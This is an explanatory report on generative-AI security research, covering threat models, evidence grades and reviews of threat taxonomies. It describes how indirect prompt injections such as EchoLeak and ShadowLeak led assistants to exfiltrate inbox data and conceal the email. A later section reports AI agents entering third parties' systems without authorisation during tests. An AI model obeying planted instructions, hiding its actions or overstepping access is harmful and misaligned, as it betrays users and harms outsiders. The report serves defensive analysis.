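# Early-stage security research on generative AI: what threat analysis has and has not established

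## What a threat model is and what counts as evidence for one

Generative AI security is the part of computer security that deals with how outsiders can attack systems that produce text, images or code, and how those systems' own users can put them to harmful use. Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. The field is young, and its best-known attack, prompt injection, got its name only in 2022, but governments and standards bodies already write rules based on its findings. A finding may be an argument that an attack should work, a success in a laboratory, a flaw in a product on sale, or a theft that somebody committed. To tell these apart, readers need some background on how the systems work and an exact way of stating what an attacker can do.

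### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one until an answer is complete. In an ordinary application, that sequence combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the software adds for the request, such as a web page or an email. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so anyone who can write the data can try to insert an instruction. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this arrangement.

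In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the input as data whatever it contains. Language models provide no basis for a similar fix, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training the model to give priority to instructions, but David C thinks it very possible that nothing will ever eliminate the flaw completely.

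An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending email or running code. Software reads the model's output, carries out the step it specifies, and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. This loop keeps bringing in outside material during the task, often from pages or messages that the user never looked at. An attacker who manipulates the output can therefore cause harmful actions as well as bad answers. According to David C, the damage could be as bad as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

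### The basic attacks

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a model reads makes it act against its instructions. A user may type the text, or it may be hidden in outside content such as a web page or email, in which case the injection is indirect. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In data poisoning, someone places material in a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present, it has a backdoor.

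Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM in the Middle*, a review of threats to systems built on language models, that the literature often uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. The difference matters for security because it determines who needs protection from whom. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas an indirect prompt injection comes from a third party and, as NIST points out, often harms the user.

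### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what needs protection, who might attack it, what they can do and know, and what harm would follow. It is one product of a wider practice that security engineers call "threat modelling". An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine lists four questions for that practice, taken from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is building, how that could fail, how to respond, and whether the response was adequate. A threat model as defined here covers only the second question.

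Take an email assistant that reads an employee's incoming messages, can search the files the employee can open, and answers questions such as "What came in this morning?"

| Part | The email assistant |
|---|---|
| Asset | Confidential messages and files that the assistant can open |
| Attacker | An outsider with no account at the company |
| Access | Can send the employee an email; cannot type anything to the assistant |
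| Knowledge | Knows which product the company uses and something of its filters; cannot inspect the model |
| Goal | Make the assistant pass the contents of files to the outside |
| Harm | The company loses trade secrets or its customers' personal data |

Changing any row changes the claim. If the attacker must already be an employee, the threat is narrower and ordinary workplace controls apply. If the assistant has no route to the outside, the attacker can't achieve the goal even when the model follows every instruction. NIST defines standard terms for several of the rows. Access may mean control over training data, the model itself, the queries, or resources that the model reads while running. The attacker in the email assistant example controls only those resources. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", meaning full knowledge of the system, to "black-box", meaning almost none.

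EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security found in January 2025, closely resembles the example. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out its threat model: an outsider wants internal information, cannot query Copilot, and can send email to an employee. They add two conditions that are easy to overlook. The email has to get past the spam filter, and the employee has to ask Copilot a question now and then in the course of normal work. Security researchers call the attack "zero-click" because nobody has to click on anything. The threat model doesn't specify what the attacker knows. This is a gap because the working attack had to defeat a detector of injected instructions, a filter on links and a restriction on outside domains, and its likelihood depends partly on how an ordinary criminal would learn enough about these defenses.

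### Possible, effective, attempted, costly

Discussions of AI security often run four questions together. Is the attack possible? How often does it work? How often does anyone try it? What does it cost the victim? A single demonstration answers the first and none of the others. The last three combine into a rough sum:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × share of attempts that succeed × loss per success

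The harm an attack causes depends on how often it is attempted as well as how often it succeeds. Hypothetically, a prompt injection that succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts would produce 10,000 victims if a criminal group sent it to 100 million mailboxes. An injection that succeeds in 80 percent of laboratory trials would cause no loss if nobody sent it. Multiplying a laboratory success rate by the number of attempts does not reliably predict harm, because attackers drop what fails, refine what works, and lose their advantage when the vendor repairs the flaw. NIST warns that current evaluations may understate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could achieve, and that they describe a model at only one moment.

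Severity scores can cause the same confusion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 on the usual ten-point scale for software flaws, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both ratings describe what the flaw would allow, which is an attack over the network that discloses information without needing privileges or any action by the user. They don't measure how many people tried it, and Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers.

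### Five grades of evidence

This report sorts evidence about attacks into five grades: argued in principle, shown in a laboratory, shown on a deployed product, seen in real attacks, and measured in frequency and loss. These grades are not an established standard. They rank how much has been observed, not how dangerous the attack is.

An attack argued in principle rests on reasoning about how the system works. David C gives an example in which a recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. He presents this as an illustration, not a report of an event. The argument is good, but it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

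Laboratory evidence comes from experiments whose conditions the researchers control. NIST cites work in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60 percent of the hidden developer instructions for certain pairings of models and datasets. This result is a measurement, but it may not hold for other pairings.

EchoLeak reached the third grade because the attack worked against a service that businesses were using. So did ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a crafted email with invisible text could direct the feature to collect sensitive data from the inbox and send it to an attacker's web address. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and a fix followed in early August, with no sign of a campaign against real victims. Reddy and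 Gujral's claim that prompt injection was largely theoretical before EchoLeak seems too strong. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the Microsoft product that EchoLeak attacked, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. An emailed injection gathered inbox data and placed it in a link, though the attack still needed the user to click.

The fourth grade of evidence is a real attack. The clearest examples in NIST's taxonomy are old cases of data poisoning. In 2016 Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline after less than 24 hours because interactions with users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Someone also fed altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service for identifying malicious files, and caused it to misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from new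 input after release, so these cases do not establish that anyone has poisoned a large language model whose training ended before the public could use it. A grade applies to a claim about a particular kind of system, not to the attack in general.

For the email assistant, the fifth grade of evidence would be the share of companies running such assistants that lost data this way in a given year, with an estimate of what each loss cost. Such figures need scrutiny. IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017) lists "the shoddy methodology behind cybercrime's scary numbers" among the Microsoft researcher's topics.

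A published precedent for such a scale is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Its *Updates* (2025) define three levels of "technique maturity". A technique is feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and realized if a threat actor has used it in an actual incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort the catalogue by maturity. The three levels correspond roughly to the second, third and fourth grades here. The match between "demonstrated" and the third grade is loose because a realistic test system need not be a product with customers. MITRE ATLAS has no level for measured frequency or loss.

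Missing evidence at the higher grades is hard to interpret. EchoLeak has no known victims, which may mean that researchers found the flaw before attackers did. But victims might not have noticed an attack, because it instructed Copilot not to mention the email, and Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen at most a broken image. A lack of customer reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody was attacked, and that conclusion depends mainly on the vendor's own search for traces.

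### Why a claim of security is easier to break than to prove

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives the general form of this difficulty. A successful attack refutes the claim that a system will avoid harm, but no observation, including any number of failed attacks, can prove that claim, because the harm may not have happened yet.

The argument also applies to countermeasures, though less obviously. Suppose someone claims that a countermeasure is necessary, meaning that every secure system has it. To refute this, a critic would have to produce a secure system that lacks it, which is impossible because nobody can ever establish that a system is secure. Herley mentions that he had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the rule that such passwords are insecure, since someone could still guess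 his.

Changing "harm will occur without X" to "harm can occur without X" does not make the claim testable, because the new version means only that whatever X does not rule out remains possible. The milder claim that X improves security is also hard to refute. If people with and without the measure fare equally well, its defenders can reply that, like a lifeboat, it shows no benefit until disaster strikes. They can also reply that the attack is too rare to detect easily, since a comparison would need millions of users over several years if the attack hits one user in a million each year.

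Herley worries that security advice then only accumulates, because new attacks are reasons to add measures and nothing provides a reason to remove them. By his account, a user who followed the rule of using a unique password for every account would have to memorise 4,525 random bits for 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi.

His remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. Nothing could refute the claim "An email assistant without an injection filter is insecure." A testable version is "Among companies that receive this set of injected emails, those with the filter will lose data less often," which would be refuted if both groups lost data equally often. Naming a period also helps, because a prediction of a breach by the end of next year can turn out to be wrong.

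The argument also applies to pessimistic claims. If no test can show that a defence is secure, no test can refute the claim that every defence against prompt injection will eventually fail. David C's case for something close to that claim rests, as it must, on how language models work.

### Where guarantees and tests still help

Proofs still have value. Herley exempts claims that a measure is sufficient from this criticism, and gives the example of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over an open line. It is proven secure on the assumption that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve. If the assumption is wrong, a successful attack will reveal it, so the claim can be corrected. The proof does not imply that Diffie-Hellman is the only safe way to exchange a key.

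Such a guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, recount how researchers broke a version of the remote-login protocol SSH that had a security proof. The proof's mathematical model had left out the different ways real software reports errors. *The HACMS program* describes a more encouraging case, the CompCert compiler, whose developers proved that it translates programs correctly. John Regehr's testing tool found 325 bugs across various C compilers, and those in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Testing that used about six years of processor time found no errors in the part of CompCert that other compilers got wrong.

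Machine learning has guarantees of this type as well. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a system's output about a single record in its data. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of outputs, the method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε makes the two cases nearly indistinguishable. This limits how well an attacker can tell whether a given record was in the training data, even with methods not yet invented. NIST adds that differential privacy does not guarantee protection against theft of the model itself, and that practitioners often choose large values of ε, such as the 19.61 used for the 2020 US Census release. In the formula above, that value allows a factor of about 330 million, so the bound alone rules out very little.

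Failed attacks also provide some evidence, though not proof, that a system is secure. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound holds only while future attacks resemble the tested ones, and an attacker who studies the defence will design attacks that differ from them.

For the email assistant, the closest thing to a guarantee comes from controls outside the model. David C recommends conventional software safeguards that limit what the system can do, whatever text reaches the model. If the designers find and block every route by which the assistant could send data to an outsider, an injected instruction to do so will always fail. Microsoft had restricted the domains from which Copilot's answers could load images, but EchoLeak got data out through a Microsoft Teams service on the permitted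 list.

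## What the published threat models cover and what they leave out

The email assistant's threat model describes a single product. Several research groups have tried to cover the whole field by collecting attacks from published papers and sorting them by attacker, target and harm. They offer the results to developers as a guide to which threats matter for a given system. The British government has also commissioned reviews of the same literature to find gaps in the research.

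### How one review arrived at 52 threats

In their September 2025 review, Moia and colleagues followed PRISMA, a standard from medicine for reporting systematic reviews. They searched two publishers' libraries, Google Scholar and a preprint archive for papers that contained both a term such as "chatbot" and one such as "attack" or "privacy".

The search returned 2,217 references. After removing 214 duplicates, the team rejected 1,567 on their titles or abstracts and read the other 436 in full. They dropped 106 of these for lack of substantial discussion and 93 for being only loosely relevant, a step they describe as subjective. They also set aside 81 reviews, which left 156 papers on specific attacks or defences, or about two for every review. The references in those 156 papers led the team to 42 more, for a total of 198.

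Moia and colleagues drew 52 threats from this literature and assigned each to one of three kinds of damage: 17 to loss of confidentiality, 28 to loss of integrity and 7 to loss of availability. They use "integrity" broadly enough to include jailbreaks, because a jailbroken model no longer behaves as its developers intended. For each threat, they also list what part of the system the attacker targets, how the attack arrives and what the attacker must know. Black-box knowledge is enough for 43 of the 52. Six threats arise while developers are building the system and 46 once it is running.

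The number of threats on the list, 52, doesn't show how much evidence supports them. Nineteen threats are supported by only one cited work each, and four of those rely on the same work. "Model poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has 25 cited works. The 52 entries are also not all separate dangers, since nine are ways of manipulating a model through prompts and received identical CVSS ratings. Using fewer names for jailbreaking techniques would have produced a shorter list from the same papers.

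### Where the severity scores come from

Moia and colleagues scored every threat with two systems. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the scale used to rate EchoLeak, converts answers to eight questions about an attack into a number from 0 to 10. The Risk Rating from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, uses twelve factors, each scored from 0 to 9. The average of eight of them gives the likelihood, and the average of the other four gives the technical impact.

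To answer the questions, Moia and colleagues invented a scenario for each threat in which an adversary carries it out. They assumed that the target met the attack's preconditions and had a flaw that let the attack succeed. Where they could, they used the assumptions of the researchers who had proposed the attack. The scores therefore describe how bad an attack would be against a vulnerable system. Moia and colleagues say that the scores reflect their own interpretation and serve "as references rather than exact measurements".

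So severity here is based on judgement. As with EchoLeak's ratings, no input is a count of attacks or a sum of money lost. The closest input to a measure of how often people would attempt an attack is OWASP's motive factor, which estimates how large the attacker's reward would be. CVSS has optional metrics that account for whether working exploits exist, but the team left them out, partly because some of them suit only flaws in particular products. The team also left out the effect on the victim's business, which varies from company to company.

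One entry shows how much depends on the scenario. Moia and colleagues give "user data exfiltration" a CVSS score of 3.1, which counts as low. For an attack that harms only confidentiality and stays within one component, the CVSS formula is

score = 6.42 × C + 8.22 × V × X × P × U, rounded up to one decimal place

C is 0.22 for a limited loss of confidential data and 0.56 for a serious one. V is 0.85 for an attack over a network, and P is 0.85 for an attacker who needs no account. X is 0.44 if the attack is hard to carry out and 0.77 if it is easy. U is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. Changing the answers one at a time gives these scores:

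| Judgement about the attack | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Limited loss, hard to carry out, victim must act (the answers of Moia and colleagues) | 3.1 | Low |
| Serious loss, hard to carry out, victim must act | 5.3 | Medium |
| Serious loss, hard to carry out, victim need not act | 5.9 | Medium |
| Serious loss, easy to carry out, victim need not act | 7.5 | High |

The score in the last row equals the one the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak, another attack of this kind. The list's "low" rating and EchoLeak's score could both be correct, because the scenarios differ. But a security manager who looks up this threat in the list will find "low" and may not notice that the rating applies to one hypothetical attack.

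The two scales also give different labels to 23 of the 52 threats, with OWASP's label higher in 17 cases and lower in 6. Six threats are critical on OWASP's scale, and none are critical on CVSS. User data exfiltration and the leaking of a developer's hidden instructions are each low on one scale and high on the other.

Part of the trouble comes from cut-off points. OWASP sorts the average likelihood and average impact into low, medium or high before combining them. Moia and colleagues multiplied the two averages to check the resulting labels. They found that "inhibiting capabilities", an attack that stops a model from doing its job, scored about 33 but was rated only "medium", while user data exfiltration scored about 24 and was rated "high". The first threat's likelihood of 5.75 falls just below the cut-off of 6 for "high".

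A few results are similar on both scales. Remote code execution, in which the attacker gets the system to run a program of their choosing, ranks second on CVSS and first on OWASP's scale. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the same people scored the threats on both scales from the same scenario. Moia and colleagues do not expect the analysis to vary much unless new information emerges. Other teams could check this by scoring the 52 threats without seeing the published scores.

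### Matching threats to systems

The review's account of which threats apply to which systems is better supported. Moia and colleagues distinguish three ways of developing a system: training a model from scratch, training an existing one further (fine-tuning), and preparing a collection of documents for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. A running system may be a chatbot, an application that queries a model on the user's behalf, or an agent.

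Seven design choices then narrow each case: where the training data comes from, where the system runs, whose software libraries it uses, whether users share one model, how prompts arrive, what outside resources the model can reach, and whether it keeps learning after release. The team analyzed four combinations in detail with STRIDE, a checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

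The threats depend on where the model runs. If it runs on the user's phone, an attacker who has the phone can take the model apart, query it without limit and measure side effects such as power use. If it runs on a company's servers, that kind of reverse engineering is no longer a threat, but employees with access to the servers and people who intercept the traffic become threats. Impersonating the user scores lower on the phone (5.0) than on a server (6.4) because the attacker would need to get hold of the phone.

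This reasoning depends much less on guesswork than the scores do. An attack that corrupts a model through its users' feedback can't work on a system that never learns from feedback. For the email assistant, the same procedure would remove that attack from the list and keep every attack that arrives in outside text. The procedure doesn't show how likely the remaining attacks are, but a company can still act on the result.

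### Two surveys from 2026

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, group vulnerabilities by the stage at which they arise: data collection, pretraining, later training to align the model's behaviour, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool and agent execution, or deployment and maintenance. They argue that the name of an attack gives too little information. The same malicious sentence may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. "Poisoning" may refer to training data, a document store, a tool description or a monitoring log, and each needs a different defence.

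Their method was looser than that of Moia and colleagues. They began with papers they already considered important, followed the citations, and checked the result against lists from OWASP, MITRE and NIST. They say they aimed to organise the literature rather than measure it. The survey is therefore useful for classifying threats, but how much space a topic gets is not evidence of how much research exists on it.

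In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) did try to measure the research on models that customers rent over the internet, which is how most people use them. From 2,316 records they selected 120 studies: 52 of attacks, 50 of defences and 18 measurement or benchmark studies. One author classified all of them and a second independently classified 30. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.94 for the type of study to 0.71 for whether researchers had tested a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed against that particular defence.

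Zhou and colleagues noticed that different lines of research assume different attackers. In research on jailbreaks the attacker is the user, and in research on injected instructions it is a third party. Researchers who study computing with encrypted data assume that the provider wants to read what its customers send, while those who study model theft treat the provider as the victim. Each assumption is reasonable for its own purpose, but a customer faces all these attackers at once, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

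Their own list has six classes of attacker:

- users who can only send queries;
- customers who upload training data to adapt the model;
- people who plant content that the model will read;
- observers who learn something from timing or from the size of encrypted messages;
- the provider itself, or a reseller;
- suppliers of tampered data, models or software.

The provider is the unusual entry, since most research trusts it. Zhou and colleagues add a security goal to go with it, "service integrity", which requires that customers get the model they pay for at the advertised price. In simplified notation, for every request x in the customer's workload,

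D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε and cost(x) = π(usage(x))

S(x) is the distribution of answers from whatever the provider runs, and M*(x) is the distribution from the model in the contract. D measures how far apart they are, ε is the permitted difference, and π is the published price formula. A reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model breaks the first condition, and one that overstates the number of tokens breaks the second.

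Of the 120 studies, 44.2 percent deal with behavioural integrity, which means keeping the model to the policies it should follow. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together account for 13.3 percent. The real imbalance is probably larger, because the researchers took only representative papers from the many on behavioural integrity but tried to find everything on the neglected topics.

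They also found that researchers tested defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they tested attacks. The literature therefore contains relatively more evidence that attacks work on real products than that defences do.

### What agreement between lists proves

Nearly every list of threats includes prompt injection, data poisoning and the leaking of private data. This agreement is weaker evidence that the threats matter if some teams started from others' lists. Suppose a careful reviewer has a one-in-five chance of including a threat that doesn't matter in practice. The chance that three reviewers all include it is 1 in 125 if they work independently, but close to one in five if two of them start from the first one's list.

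The published lists resemble the second case more than the first. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang checked their survey against OWASP, MITRE and NIST. Moia and colleagues based their three kinds of damage on NIST's classification, and they cite OWASP's list of the top ten risks to language-model applications throughout their account of attacks and defences. They also searched several of the same databases as Zhou and colleagues. The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* added expert interviews to its two literature reviews. This widens the range of sources, though an expert may have learned about a threat from the same papers.

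Threat taxonomies can usefully draw on the same literature, since shared terms help people compare notes and cross-checking catches omissions. Agreement between the lists shows that researchers recognise a threat and consider it worth defending against. Showing that the threat is common or damaging would require evidence independent of that literature, such as incident reports, insurance claims or logs from systems under attack.

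Tracing a single attack through the lists shows that they also agree less than they seem to. Suppose an outsider gets a document into a company's files, and the document contains a hidden instruction for the assistant that will retrieve it. Moia and colleagues list "RAG poisoning" as an integrity threat with a CVSS score of 4.2. They treat indirect prompt injection as a delivery method for this and many other entries, not as a threat in itself. If the instruction makes the assistant reveal data, the attack also matches user data exfiltration, which they list under confidentiality, and if it makes the assistant useless, the attack belongs under availability.

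Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify the same document under the retrieval and memory stage. They list indirect prompt injection as one risk at that stage, poisoned document collections as one weakness that leads to it, and an "external-content adversary" as the attacker. They expect the categories to overlap, and note that one attack may combine a poisoned document, hidden characters, a leaked prompt and a tool with too many privileges.

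Moia and colleagues split the attack into several entries with different severities, whereas Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe it as one route through the system. Both treatments are sensible, but they produce different threat counts. A claim such as "most threats concern integrity" therefore depends partly on how a list divides and categorizes attacks. Threat descriptions are easier to compare across lists when they state who the attacker is and what the attacker can write to, because those facts stay the same under any category.

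### Gaps found by counting papers

A different way to look for omissions is to map the literature and see where it is thin. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked Lancaster University to do this. According to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*, the team used data-driven techniques to identify more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources published since 2020, extract their themes and quantify the gaps. They named five areas that need more work:

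- ways to guarantee or verify the integrity of data that AI systems use;
- the security of the infrastructure under generative and agentic systems;
- risks that end users cause or suffer, for example by relying on false or malicious output;
- the provenance of models and data from third parties;
- the safe disposal of AI systems at the end of their life.

They also described agents as an emerging threat with significant research gaps, and expect more work on them as agents spread.

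The surveys above support the point about disposal. Moia and colleagues end their life cycle with operation, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang end theirs with maintenance, and Zhou and colleagues describe a service that is still running. None of the 52 threats involves a discarded model. The UK government nevertheless added a principle on end of life to its code of practice for AI security. This may well be prudent, since a retired model can still contain confidential training data, but the research reviewed here offers little evidence of how large the risk is.

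The gap in data integrity that Lancaster University found is a lack of assurance methods that would let a developer verify that a dataset is sound. Attacks on data, by contrast, are among the best-studied topics in the field. The end-user gap may partly come from how researchers define their subject. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, exclude false answers that no attacker caused, which is reasonable for a security survey. If every survey does the same, though, nobody studies the employees who act on those answers.

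Counting papers can show that a subject has attracted little research. Whether it deserves more depends on how much harm it could do, which the count doesn't measure. New subjects, agents in particular, also look small in a collection that goes back to 2020 because researchers have had less time to publish on them.

Other reviews of the literature show a similar pattern. *Bridging AI Governance and Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Wei, Chang and Sha, 2026) used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups documents by the words they share. It found that threats and controls dominated, while governance, effects on society and the use of AI in attacks appeared less often.

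The UK government also commissioned a narrower review from the University of Greenwich, on the security of open-source software and open-source AI. In *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues (2026) screened 14,561 academic records and kept 43. They added 172 records of grey literature, meaning reports, standards and guidance published outside academic journals. They found significant gaps, above all in the upstream governance of open-source AI, that is, how projects control what goes into a shared model or library before others build on it.

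The figure of 14,561 is the size of the team's search, while the academic findings rest on 43 studies. An earlier government-commissioned review, Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, likewise covered about 18,000 publications and reported on some 415. Broad search terms always bring in irrelevant papers, so the small yield is no criticism of either team, but policymakers who quote the larger number overstate the evidence.

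The Greenwich study includes four grey-literature records for every academic one, and many come from security authorities and standards bodies. Such guidance consists of recommendations, and several documents may rest on the same few studies. Vasudevan and colleagues supplemented the academic and grey literature with an analysis of GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. This addition is useful because it draws on the sites that host the projects, so it doesn't depend on what earlier authors chose to write about.

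### When the agent is the intruder

Most published threat models assume that a person outside the system starts the attack. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had gained access to third parties' systems without authorisation during tests, incidents that ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes as autonomous hacking. An attempt to fill in the parts of a threat model for such a case quickly runs into difficulty:

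| Part | An agent that enters a third party's system |
|---|---|
| Asset | Systems and data of an organisation that may have no part in the test |
| Attacker | No human outsider; the agent takes the harmful steps |
| Access | The tools and connections that the testers provide, and anything the agent gains with them |
| Knowledge | What the model learned in training and what it finds during the task |
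| Goal | Uncertain; it may be the assigned task, pursued by a route that nobody approved |
| Harm | A stranger's data or services are compromised |

Moia and colleagues have no category for this attacker. The closest is insiders, which covers incompetence as well as malice and so allows for unintended harm, but they define insiders as employees or partners. In their list, an agent is something an adversary exploits. Even "agent infection", in which malicious instructions spread between agents, begins with someone who writes the instructions.

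Zhou and colleagues' threat model includes neither a service that attacks an unconnected organisation nor that organisation as a victim. It treats the provider as a possible adversary, but only against its own customers, by reading their data, substituting models or misreporting usage. Third parties appear only as sources of content that might attack the service.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang come closer. They define a vulnerability as a weakness that can be exploited or triggered by accident. One of their eight security objectives is "agency control", which requires a model to act within the user's intent, its tool privileges and the organisation's policy. An agent that enters a third party's system without permission violates this objective whether or not an attacker was involved. However, none of the seven rows in their table of attackers is for the agent, so an analyst could state what went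 wrong but would have to leave the attacker blank.

*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a systematic review, extends the threat model to autonomy and to decisions that unfold through feedback. This allows for harm that develops over many steps, which a model limited to single malicious inputs misses. The extension still concerns adversarial vulnerability, though, which is a different problem from an agent going wrong without an adversary.

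There is a reasonable case for leaving such agents out. Security analysts use an attacker's goal to predict behaviour. They expect a thief, for example, to look for the easiest way to something valuable and give up when the effort and risk outweigh the reward. If nobody can say what an agent is after, analysts can't make that kind of prediction, and the methods engineers use for accidents may suit the problem better. Many of the controls are the same in either case. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend minimal privileges, isolated environments and human approval for agents, all of which limit the damage whether the cause is a planted instruction or the agent's own choice of method.

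The omission also matters less to the organisation that suffers the intrusion, because ordinary threat models have always included outsiders who attack over the network, and the agent is one of them. The gap is in the threat models of companies that test or run agents. These models need to treat the company's own system as a possible source of attack and include the risk to strangers who never agreed to take part.

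## An audit of 72 research papers

The lists of threats can't be more reliable than the research behind them. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked the methods used in part of that research, 72 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and December 2024 at eight leading conferences, four on security and four on software engineering. The team looked for nine "pitfalls", common flaws of method that can distort a result or prevent others from reproducing it, and found at least one in every paper.

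### How the reviewers reached their verdicts

Evertz and colleagues started with more than 1,000 candidate papers from keyword searches and kept those whose main contribution depended on a language model. Each paper they kept either studied the security of such models or used one for a security task, such as finding flaws in code. Two reviewers from a team of fifteen judged each paper independently, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. Of the 648 verdicts (72 papers times nine pitfalls), 25 went to a larger group.

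The reviewers labelled a pitfall "present" if it affected the whole paper, "partly present" if it affected some of the results, and "likely present" if they had strong indirect evidence but no proof. For example, if a test set was on the web before a developer gathered a model's training data, the model has probably seen the answers. The other labels were "not present", "does not apply" and "unclear from text".

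Every paper had at least one pitfall, counting only those marked "present" or "partly present" and leaving out those that reviewers merely suspected. This finding depends heavily on one strict rule. Reviewers marked "model ambiguity" as present if a paper omitted even one detail needed to identify the model, such as the version or the access method. They found this pitfall in 62 of the 72 papers.

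The other headline figure is that authors discussed only 15.7 percent of the pitfalls in their papers, or 41 of 261 cases across the nine pitfalls. Unlike the first, this figure includes cases where a pitfall was only "likely present". There were at least 74 of these, and authors discussed just one. Excluding them raises the share to between 21 and 22 percent, which is still low.

Reviewers agreed much more on some pitfalls than on others. Evertz and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's. Kappa was 0.77 for prompt sensitivity and 0.69 for model ambiguity, but only 0.28 for data leakage and 0.27 for the surrogate fallacy. This low agreement is a reason for some caution about the counts for data leakage and the surrogate fallacy, which are the most common pitfalls after model ambiguity.

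### The nine pitfalls

Data leakage occurs when a model has trained on the material that researchers later use to test it. Few developers say exactly what they train on, so the audit classed 27 of the 47 cases as only "likely" leakage.

Three other pitfalls concern data. "Data poisoning" here means that researchers trained a model on internet material without checking it for tampering, whether or not any had occurred. "Model collapse" is the risk of training a model on text that other models wrote, which can pass on their errors and reduce variety. "Label inaccuracy" arises when a language model marks the answers and nobody checks the marking. In jailbreak research, this marking often determines whether an attack counts as a success.

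A model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason, a problem the team calls "spurious correlations". For example, a detector of flawed code might rely on variable names that happen to be common in the flawed examples. "Context truncation" occurs when the input is longer than the model can process, so the software cuts some of it off. "Prompt sensitivity" covers studies that give every model the same instructions without trying other wordings, although a small change in wording can produce a very different answer.

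Authors commit the "surrogate fallacy" when they test one model and draw conclusions about others, for instance by attacking a small open model and claiming the attack works on GPT. Reviewers marked the fallacy as partly present when a paper made vague claims about "LLMs" in general. "Model ambiguity" means a reader can't tell exactly which model the authors tested.

| Pitfall | Present | Partly or likely present | Papers affected, of 72 | Cases discussed |
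|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | 53 | 9 | 62 | 0 |
| Data leakage | 15 | 32 | 47 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy | 14 | 20 | 34 | 5 |
| Context truncation | 14 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | 13 | 10 | 23 | 5 |
| Spurious correlations | 4 | 18 | 22 | 2 |
| Data poisoning | 3 | 18 | 21 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy | 8 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Model collapse | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0 |

The totals for data poisoning and model collapse come from Evertz and colleagues' conference slides. The slides list 20 papers for prompt sensitivity and the paper lists 23, but only 23 matches the published 15.7 percent.

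### What the experiments measured

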